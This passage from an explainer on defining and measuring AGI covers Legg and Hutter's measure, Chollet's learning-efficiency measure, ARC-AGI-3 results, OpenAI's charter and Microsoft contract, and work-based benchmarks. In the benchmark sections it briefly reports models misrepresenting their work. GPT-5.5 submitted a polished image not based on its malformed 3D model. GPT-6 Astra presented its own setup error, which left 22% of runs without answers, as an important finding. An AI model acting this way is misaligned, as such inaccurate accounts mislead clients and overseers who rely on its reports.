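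Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. To find K, a programmer would have to find a program that describes the environment and rule out every shorter one. Some of the shorter programs will still be running whenever the programmer checks, and no general method can tell whether they will ever stop. Someone who finds a 500-bit description therefore knows that K is at most 500, but may never learn whether a 400-bit description exists.

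The weights also depend on the programming language. Suppose the same three environments took 3, 4 and 5 bits to describe in another language. The specialist would then score 0.125 and the generalist about 0.16, reversing their ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the language can change how agents rank, but they expect this to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the languages are simple.

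A tester could approximate the score by generating environments at random and trying the agent in each. Legg and Veness (2011) describe the problem of approximating it as "not straightforward" and address it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The AGI Society lists a related proposal, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which also uses computer-generated environments and accommodates agents that run at very different speeds.

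### Chollet's measure of learning

An agent can earn reward in Legg and Hutter's equation with knowledge its developers gave it. No developer could prepare an agent for infinitely many environments, but any real test has a limited number, and there the old problem of bought skill returns. Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system learns. He also rejects the idea of a single scale for all possible minds, and limits the comparison to a chosen set of tasks, in practice the ones that matter to people. In outline, each task contributes

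value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks. Value is how much people care about the task, and skill is the level the system reaches. Priors are the part of the solution that the system contains before it starts, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is the part of the solution that the system could not get by combining what it started with and the simplest program that handles its training examples.

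Suppose two systems reach the same level of skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. If one needs 0.2 of experience and the other needs 0.5, their ratios are 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1, so the quicker learner scores twice as high. A system with the answer built in scores almost nothing, however well it performs, because the task's generalization difficulty for that system is close to zero.

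Chollet illustrates generalization with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. The next point, −0.1, is also true, so the rule fails. A program that stored both earlier points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, though it would have been longer. Chollet concludes that a learner has to keep information it has not yet needed, in case it matters later. This complicates the use of Occam's razor, because the shortest program that fits past data may leave out useful information.

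Chollet's equation is no easier to compute than Legg and Hutter's, because it also depends on the lengths of shortest programs. He offers it as a guide for designing tests and accepts that other definitions may be valid. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but grants that it is a sign of intelligence. Legg and Hutter had raised a similar doubt by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may adapt faster, but the adult can do far more and makes fewer mistakes. A machine that learned like a bright child but had not yet learned anything would be a remarkable invention, but few people would call it AGI until it had been educated.

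### Games without instructions

Along with his definition, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to find the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. In 2020 the best competition entry solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. OpenAI's o3 later reached 87.5%. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that o3 was still not AGI and proposes a broader test. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, appeared in March 2025. By that December the best commercial model had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026.

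ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, press an undo button or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover how the guards and moving patrols in a maze behave. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little. The designers assume the player understands only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that some things move with a purpose.

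The score depends on how many actions a player takes, because a player who understands a game needs fewer. For each level, testers divide the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the machine needed, and square the result. If the human took 10 actions, a machine that took 20 gets 25%, and one that took 100 gets 1%. Private reasoning does not count as an action. Later levels count more toward the score than earlier ones.

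The foundation advertises the games as 100% solvable by humans, but the designers could keep a game as long as at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished. The human baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed it. OpenAI estimates from the records of play that the average human tester would have scored 48%. A machine with a full score has therefore matched people who were good at the games, rather than the average tester.

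### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At the launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The table uses scores from *ARC-AGI-3* and from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and results list. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives the November scores for the standard harness in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

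| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | – |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember from one move to the next. In July, OpenAI's engineers investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple-looking games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two causes. The official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. The software also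 dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The engineers built a harness that kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of discarding it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, while in the adapted one it keeps its private reasoning and the software condenses long histories. For GPT-6 Astra, the choice of harness affected scores more than the reasoning effort setting did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows scores from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness, depending on the effort setting. On the adapted harness, the model scored 96.7% even with effort set to "none".

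Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did this. On the standard harness, the score still rose sharply, from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. The harness also affects which model comes first. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra led on the adapted one.

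The foundation originally rejected special harnesses because it didn't want to measure the ingenuity of the people who built them. It had hired researchers to write one around three public games. Their software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of a fourth game but left it at 0.0% on a fifth. That is a good reason to exclude software that contains strategies, but the adapted harness contains no advice about games, and OpenAI uses the same memory features in ChatGPT. Human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The adapted score is therefore the better measure of how well a model learns during a game, while the standard score measures how well it performs when it must decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should do well under that condition too.

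When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a full score would not prove a system was AGI. It repeated the warning in September, when OpenAI's president was saying he thought AGI had arrived. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and many real problems, such as bringing up a child or running a hospital, have neither.

### What the count of actions leaves out

GPT-6 Astra learned the games faster than people, measured by the number of actions. On the adapted harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected efficiency to remain a human advantage. But this comparison leaves out the cost of computing. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. Human testers earned about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 for each one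 they completed.

The count also leaves out everything a model learned before it saw the game, which Chollet's equation would include under priors. Developers could train a model on millions of similar games they had generated, making it skilled at the whole genre without seeing the secret test. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle, referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC-AGI files use that numbering, but the instructions mentioned neither the numbering nor the name of the test.

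It is harder to tell whether the same has happened with the games. Guanghan Ning maintains a private collection of interactive puzzle games called Witness. Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less there than on ARC-AGI-3, The Decoder reported. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though the test can't establish what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the developers of ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning and that a game with familiar mechanics may not test novelty. Kamradt is right that two games can't settle the matter. But a model that can state the rules before its first move cannot have learned them by playing, so a low action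 count is not always evidence of quick learning.

### Learning from little data

Joscha Bach, an AI researcher who has long worked on AGI, thinks that current systems learn too wastefully to qualify. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. It would be more compact than a human being and would have read far less, yet it would learn and reason much better. Taken literally, this standard is well above human level, so a machine could learn as efficiently as a person and still fail it. The more modest complaint that models need far more text than people do is harder to answer.

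Chollet's equation is more lenient on this point, because it counts only the prior knowledge that is relevant to a task. Little on the internet helps with an unfamiliar game about coloured blocks, so a model trained on the whole internet loses hardly any credit for learning that game. It would lose much more for learning to draft a contract, because its training data includes so many contracts. People have prior knowledge too. Chollet argues that they learn efficiently because evolution has equipped them with assumptions about objects, space and other people. A fair comparison between people and models would have to include those assumptions, and nobody knows how to count them.

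In September, after using GPT-6 Astra, Goertzel told Musser that it lacked a creative spark and did only what he could do himself, though faster. Two months later, Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Although a mathematician guided the work, the proof makes it hard to say the same of the best models in general.

### Learning after release

Developers usually train a model and then release it with its internal settings fixed, so what users tell it doesn't change those settings. In Chollet's terms, the training process is the intelligent system, and the finished network is a "skill program", a product of intelligence that is not itself intelligent. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that this division is too simple, because a finished model can work out the rules of a new game from the record of its own moves. That is a kind of learning, even if the model retains nothing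 afterwards.

*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines efficiency in learning as the useful structure a system gains for each unit of energy it spends. A system that has stopped learning has an efficiency of zero for that period. Its intelligence is not zero, though, because it still has the structure it gained earlier, just as a retired professor who learns nothing new still knows a great deal.

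ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether a model's learning produces lasting improvement, which a model would need to count as AGI under ARC Prize's own definition. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Those skills include languages and trades, which no one learns in the twenty minutes or so that people were meant to need for each ARC-AGI-3 game. The score also doesn't show whether playing ten games makes a model better at the eleventh. Todd, writing before GPT-6, listed learning from more than about a week of experience among the things at which models were worse than almost all humans. Saved notes may extend that period, but noting that a client dislikes long emails is different from becoming a better writer.

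### Whether people have general intelligence

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialized and seems general only because people don't notice the problems they can't grasp. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree, but argued that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words. He agreed that a person with unlimited pens and paper could compute anything, but said they would be hopelessly inefficient at most of it.

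Chollet had already argued in 2019 that human intelligence is specialized. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than one of the simplest computer methods. People can handle shapes in two dimensions, have trouble with three and can't handle four. Chollet compares the mind to the body. A fit person can swim, climb and play basketball, although none of these drove human evolution, but would die immediately on Venus.

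Hassabis is right about what a brain could learn with unlimited time, but his point doesn't help much with definitions based on efficiency. Legg and Hutter observe that a system with very little intelligence can solve a problem if it has time to try every possible answer. They also suspected that people might not score especially high on their scale, because so much of the brain is specialized for signals from human eyes and ears. By that standard LeCun has the better argument, and "human-level" would be a more accurate name than "general".

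Hassabis continues to pursue AGI, while LeCun and three co-authors argued in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that researchers should give up generality as a goal and build systems that specialize and can quickly learn to outperform people at important tasks. Chollet keeps the word "general" but applies it to the range of things people can do. This makes AGI a coherent goal even if human intelligence is specialized, though someone still has to decide which human tasks to include and how much weight to give each.

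## AGI as doing most paid work

Anyone who defines AGI by human tasks has to decide which tasks count and how much. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI uses the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which in effect leaves that choice to employers and customers. Under this definition, a machine with a poor memory could qualify if few people paid for work that required a good one. OpenAI has used other wordings too. *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy. The charter's wording is more specific, but each of its phrases can be read in more than one way.

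### What the charter counts

"Highly autonomous" excludes a machine that works only under supervision. If a lawyer asks a program to draft a contract, corrects two clauses and sends it to a client, the lawyer and the program have done the work together. The charter sets no limit on how often a system may ask for help, and human employees often ask for help too.

"Outperform humans" could mean doing the work better, or doing it well enough at a lower price. Any definition meant to predict what employers will do has to include price. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. But they can compete with people on cost in only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

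The phrase also does not specify which humans the machine must beat. Morris and colleagues took the charter to require performance at the 99th percentile of skilled adults, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats "at or above human level" as a similar standard.

"Most" is even harder to define, because work can be counted in several ways. Suppose an economy has 100 workers in three occupations, and a machine without a body can do all the office work.

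| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Can the machine do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 60 | $30,000 | $1.8 million | No |
| Bookkeeper | 30 | $60,000 | $1.8 million | Yes |
| Lawyer | 10 | $300,000 | $3.0 million | Yes |

The machine can do two of the three occupations, which account for 73% of all pay but only 40% of jobs. Counting tasks could give another answer, because a machine that did nine-tenths of the tasks in every occupation but needed a person for the rest would do most tasks without doing any complete job.

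The charter makes no exception for physical work, which people pay for. Anthropic estimates that the physical tasks robots can perform take up 34% of American working hours. If those tasks are three-quarters of physical work by time, all physical work takes up about 45% of hours. A machine that did everything else would do about 55% of work, just over half. Its share would be larger if work were measured by wages, since the workers whose tasks robots can do tend to earn less.

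Anthropic also estimates that about 80% of job tasks, by working time, are "exposed" to either robots or language models. Someone who counts tasks and ignores the machine's price might conclude from this figure that machines already meet the charter's definition, while someone who counts complete jobs and requires the machine to be cheaper would conclude from the same study that they don't.

### Work that leaves the count

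A machine can also reduce its own share of valuable work by lowering the price of what it does. Suppose customers spend $60 million a year on translation and $40 million on plumbing, and a machine learns to translate for a hundredth of the usual price. Measured at the old prices, it does 60% of the work. But if customers buy the same amount of translation as before, they now spend only $0.6 million on it, or about 1.5% of their total spending. They would have to buy about 67 times as much translation for it to make up half of their spending. Machines could therefore take over one kind of work after another without ever doing most of the work, as measured by prices at the time.

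One solution is to fix the list of work and its prices at a certain date. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, do this with 240 freelance projects that people had already completed for pay. They call the fall in the cost of the whole collection "autoflation":

autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest acceptable worker for each project ÷ total cost using people)

For example, if a machine can do a $200 project acceptably for $10 but fails at a $600 project, the total cost falls from $800 to $610, and autoflation is about 24%. The $200 project keeps its original weight in the calculation, even though nobody would pay $200 for it any more.

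A fixed list leaves out work that people invent later. When electronic calculators replaced the people who did arithmetic for a living, those people, unlike the calculators, could learn other jobs. Mazeika and colleagues argue that AI is different, because a system able to do all of today's remote work would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as they appeared, provided it had not been fitted too closely to the test. Otherwise Chollet's objection to measuring trained skill would apply. The charter doesn't specify whether AGI must do the work of 2018 or whatever work people are paid for at the time.

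### High-level machine intelligence and transformative AI

Surveys of AI experts usually ask about high-level machine intelligence, which has been defined in at least two ways. In 2016, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined it as machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In later surveys, Katja Grace and colleagues defined it as machines that outperform people at every task. The newer definition is far more demanding, because a machine doesn't meet it if people still do even one task better.

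The wording of the question strongly affects forecasts. In Grace's 2023 survey, the median estimate for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, but for "full automation of labor" it was 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so a machine that outperformed people at every task should also be able to do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the 69-year difference to how the questions were framed. Both estimates predate the AI systems of the last three years.

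Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often look for a tenfold acceleration in economic growth as a sign of it.

A machine can meet one of these definitions and fail the others. A system that did every office job exactly as well as a typical employee, but had no body, would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition if office jobs made up most professions. It would fail Grace's because it could not do physical work such as bricklaying, and it would fail the charter's if "outperform" means doing better work than people, not equal work. It would not be transformative if its owner never used it outside the laboratory. Even a widely used technology can take a long time to have its full effect. American factories had used electricity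 for two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector.

A system could also be transformative AI without being AGI. One that understood only chemistry might start another industrial revolution by discovering cheap ways to make fuel and fertilizer. But it could not do most jobs, so it would not meet the charter's definition of AGI or count as high-level machine intelligence.

### The clause in Microsoft's contract

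For several years, the definition of AGI mattered financially to OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, because under their agreement Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the changes in the terms. In 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The only public guide to where "pre-AGI" ended was the definition in OpenAI's charter, which gave no way to measure whether a system met it.

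In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a more concrete definition, according to documents that the news site The Information described in December 2024. AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This definition measured earning power, which is a poor guide to general ability. A narrow system for placing advertisements might earn $100 billion, while a system that could do any job might earn much less if competitors sold the same thing and drove down the price. The definition made more sense as a business arrangement, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI's technology could pay investors what the company had promised them.

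OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would make the declaration and stood to gain from making it early, so Microsoft had an obvious reason to want outside judges. Once the panel agreed, OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft would end. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel agreed or through 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. This version used expert opinion as the measure of AGI, though the announcement did not name the experts or give the criteria they would use.

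The panel lost its financial role six months later. Under the April 2026 terms, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The new terms depend only on time and money, which are much easier to check than intelligence. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since said that the term "AGI" no longer has a contractual trigger. Also in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new statement of the company's principles, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found less emphasis on AGI in it than in the charter.

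### Definitions in law

The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", a much broader category than AGI despite the similar name. It covers models that show significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. A model doesn't have to match people at any of those tasks, so language models that nobody would call AGI can qualify. The act applies stricter rules to models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations does.

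A threshold based on computing is easier for regulators to apply than one based on intelligence. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that it is crude, because the same amount of computing can produce models of different ability, and developers can design models to stay just below the limit.

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can work on its own for long periods towards broad goals, can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and may be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. The second requirement is closer to what most researchers mean by AGI, because a system only has to match people. The bill's definition is still far stricter than that of the White House order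 of September 2026, which applies "Super Intelligence" to AI of every kind.

### Tests made from real work

Several research groups have built tests from paid work, which at least show how far machines have come on particular kinds of it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. The occupations are among the best paid in those sectors, and at least 60% of the work in each is non-physical, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a customer. Other professionals compare the machine's work with an expert's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

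The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on projects that freelancers had sold to clients, such as an animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Each system gets the client's instructions and files. Three people decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the result and whether it is at least as good as the freelancer's.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) tests agents on long professional tasks with verifiable results. More than 250 industry experts helped develop it.

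| Test | Tasks | Average time for a person | Recent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks | 7 hours | GPT-5.5: 84.9% as good as or better than an expert's work |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects | 29 hours | Claude Fable 5: 15.8% acceptable; GPT-5.5: 6.3% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 147 public tasks, from more than 1,500 | Not given | Claude Opus 5.5: 38.2% passed; GPT-6 Astra: 34.2% |

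The GDPval figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, and the Remote Labor Index figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The figures for Agents' Last Exam come from the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*.

GPT-5.5 did about as well as experts or better on most GDPval tasks but failed at nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The kind of work matters more here than its length. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, delivered as documents and spreadsheets, while the freelance projects involve making videos, floor plans, music and three-dimensional models. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that AI models are generally weaker at such work than at text. The freelance projects also take people longer than GDPval tasks, but this does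 not seem to be why models fail at them, because the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed at longer projects than at shorter ones.

The GDPval score also depends on whether ties count. GPT-5.2 Pro, an earlier model, scored 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties. The charter requires a machine to outperform people, so strictly speaking only the wins should count. Some tasks may also have become easier since they were written. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of them are set at a time that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

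Newer models don't always do better at office work. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has no GDPval result for the model. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ran its own version of the test and rated Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, so a gap of that size means the older model would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra may have stopped too soon, since it took 24 steps per task while GPT-5.6 Sol took 45.

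On the Remote Labor Index, the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% by July 2026. Better models account for only part of the increase, because the testers also gave each agent up to 24 hours and added a second agent to criticize the first one's work. They also raised the budget from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. The July results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

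The index also shows why it matters whether "most" work is measured by number of projects or by value. In the first round of tests, the AI agent Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of the work by value, earning $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of the projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858.

Human judges make the index expensive to run, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI judge. The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but credited GPT-5.5 with completing 17.9% of the projects, nearly three times the true figure. One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows how such mistakes can happen. A client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based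 on it. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice.

Reports on Agents' Last Exam can also mislead because the leaderboard gives both a pass rate and a higher score that apparently includes credit for unfinished work. OpenAI's launch announcement gives GPT-6 Astra 59.3%, which is its leaderboard score. Its pass rate is 34.2%. The pass rates also combine all the public tasks, and on the hardest group of tasks, the systems in the original paper passed fewer than 1% on average.

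### Why doing the tasks is not doing the job

A perfect score on these tests would still not show that a machine could do most paid work. Test designers need tasks with clear instructions and results that someone can judge soon afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues therefore left out tutoring, project management and other work with clients or teams, and they warn that a system that completed every project might still do worse than people at the excluded work. They also left out search engine optimization because it takes too long to find out whether it has worked.

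In these tests, somebody has also already done part of the job by deciding what needs doing. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the agent gets one set of instructions and all the files it needs, and submits its work without asking the client anything. An employee often has to find out what a client really wants, find the right file among hundreds, and remember that the company tried the same idea last year. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* also mentions what happens between tasks, such as going to meetings and building trust with clients. OpenAI itself says most jobs involve more than tasks somebody could write down.

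Some newer tests include more of this context. One from Artificial Analysis uses projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files, and GPT-6 Astra did considerably better on it than its predecessor. But the ratings only compare models with each other, so they do not show whether an employer could replace a person with one.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on their own jobs at the research group Epoch AI. They gave leading models tasks that the staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported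 this as an important finding about the models it was testing.

A machine that meets 65% of the requirements doesn't save 65% of the labour, because a person has to find the mistakes before correcting them. Brand and Burnham expect that even perfect scores on tests like GDPval would mainly shift people's time at work from carrying out tasks to planning, delegating and checking. How this would affect wages and employment is a separate question.

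Epoch's experience suggests that automation will come one task at a time. Its researchers dropped a simple chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work.

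## How popular accounts explain AGI and where they depart from technical definitions

Most people learn about AGI from news articles, company web pages and films rather than from OpenAI's charter or DeepMind's papers. These accounts often describe something more powerful, more humanlike or more sudden than researchers' definitions require.

Seven explainers for general readers show the range of popular accounts. McKinsey's *An executive primer on artificial general intelligence*, from about 2020, is for business managers. Live Science published *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* in about 2024, and Science News published its article in early 2025. The other four are current: Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), Zeteo's *AGI, ASI, RSI?* (2026), Musser's *Scientific American* article, and IBM's page, last updated in July 2026.

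| Explainer | Level | Tasks | Autonomy | Learning | Consciousness | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Equal to people at learning | Intellectual tasks, then also senses, hand skills and reading emotions | Finds and fixes problems | Central | Not mentioned | In the sentence that defines AGI |
| Live Science | "Smarter than humans", later "human-level" | Various areas of life and knowledge | Self-control, perhaps editing its own code | Solves problems without training for them | Some "self-understanding" possible | Arrival is a point of no return |
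| Science News | Equal to people or higher | From any task down to valuable computer work | Yes | Flexible reasoning, in some versions | Not mentioned | No, but a turning point for society |
| Scienceline | Human level in the text, superintelligence in the subtitle | Anything a human can do | Yes | Across many domains | Not mentioned | Possible loss of control on arrival |
| Zeteo | Equal to people or higher | "Different areas" | Makes its own decisions | Yes | Not mentioned | In the headline |
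| Musser | Separate from generality | Open-ended | Not required | Some researchers require it | Named as a confusion | No |
| IBM | Equal to people or higher | Any task | Only in learning | From new experiences, in real time | A separate idea, though some definitions add it | No |

All seven explainers describe a machine with a broad range of abilities, and most include the ability to learn. Both features match the technical definitions. Some explainers reuse wording from others. Zeteo links the phrase "match or exceed" to IBM's page but replaces IBM's "any task" with "different areas".

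Some of the explainers also describe today's chatbots as narrow. Live Science groups ChatGPT with Facebook's simple algorithms, and IBM still calls nearly all current AI narrow. The label was doubtful even for early language models and is wrong for the models of 2026, which write contracts, learn unfamiliar games and help prove theorems.

### Superintelligence and "any task"

The subtitle of Scienceline's article calls its subject "engineered superintelligence", but the text beneath it is about machines as able as people. Live Science begins by describing machines "generally smarter than humans", a phrase OpenAI has also used, and two paragraphs later switches to human-level abilities. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence.

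Popular accounts have some excuse for describing AGI as surpassing people. The researchers who first used the term expected human-level machines to go on to do so, and Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Machines also have uneven abilities, so by the time one reaches human level at its weakest skill, it will probably be far beyond people at its strongest. But these are predictions about what would follow AGI. Including them in the definition hides the question of whether and how soon AGI would lead to superintelligence. A reader who thinks AGI must outdo everyone at everything will also reject a machine that meets most technical definitions. The wording "match or exceed" avoids the problem because it includes machines that only equal people.

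David Krueger, who runs an organization called Evitable, gave Scienceline a definition that sounds modest but has a similar effect: "anything a human can do." If "a human" means an average adult, the machine has to hold a conversation and follow the plot of a film, but not remove an appendix. If the definition covers anything that at least one human can do, the machine needs the skills of every surgeon, composer and patent lawyer at once, which nobody has ever had. A machine that only equalled the specialists would fall short of superintelligence, but it would still be far more able than any individual.

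IBM uses both standards on one page. It defines AGI as a machine that can match people on any task, but later counts a machine with the intelligence of an "average, unremarkable human being" as AGI. IBM also reproduces five tests by the psychologist Gary Marcus, which mix the two standards. A machine would have to understand the characters in a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and translate mathematical proofs into symbols. Most adults could pass the film and novel tests, but very few could write the code or translate the proofs.

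McKinsey sets a much lower bar when it measures progress. It borrows four goals from the roboticist Rodney Brooks: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. A machine that met all four could tie shoelaces and guess what people wanted, but it could not do most jobs. "Human-level" can therefore refer to anything from a child's abilities to the combined skills of every profession, and an explainer that doesn't specify which leaves the term largely undefined.

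### Consciousness and self-awareness

Live Science's "self-understanding and self-control" comes from Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book, which included both in its definition of AGI. In a practical sense, a machine understands itself if it can recognize, for example, that it is bad at counting objects in pictures. This ability, which DeepMind's framework covers under metacognition, requires no inner experience. Live Science also requires the machine to be able to edit its own code, which is odd for a human-level machine because people cannot rewrite their own brains.

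IBM distinguishes AGI from what philosophers call "strong AI", a conscious machine that has experiences, and suggests that people confuse the two because they assume consciousness must be either a cause or a result of general intelligence. The philosopher John Searle argued against strong AI in 1980 with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for arranging Chinese symbols so well that people outside think he understands their messages. Searle concluded that a program could likewise behave as if it understood without understanding anything. Philosophers still dispute this, but even if Searle is right, the man's answers are just as useful, and most technical definitions of AGI concern what a system can do.

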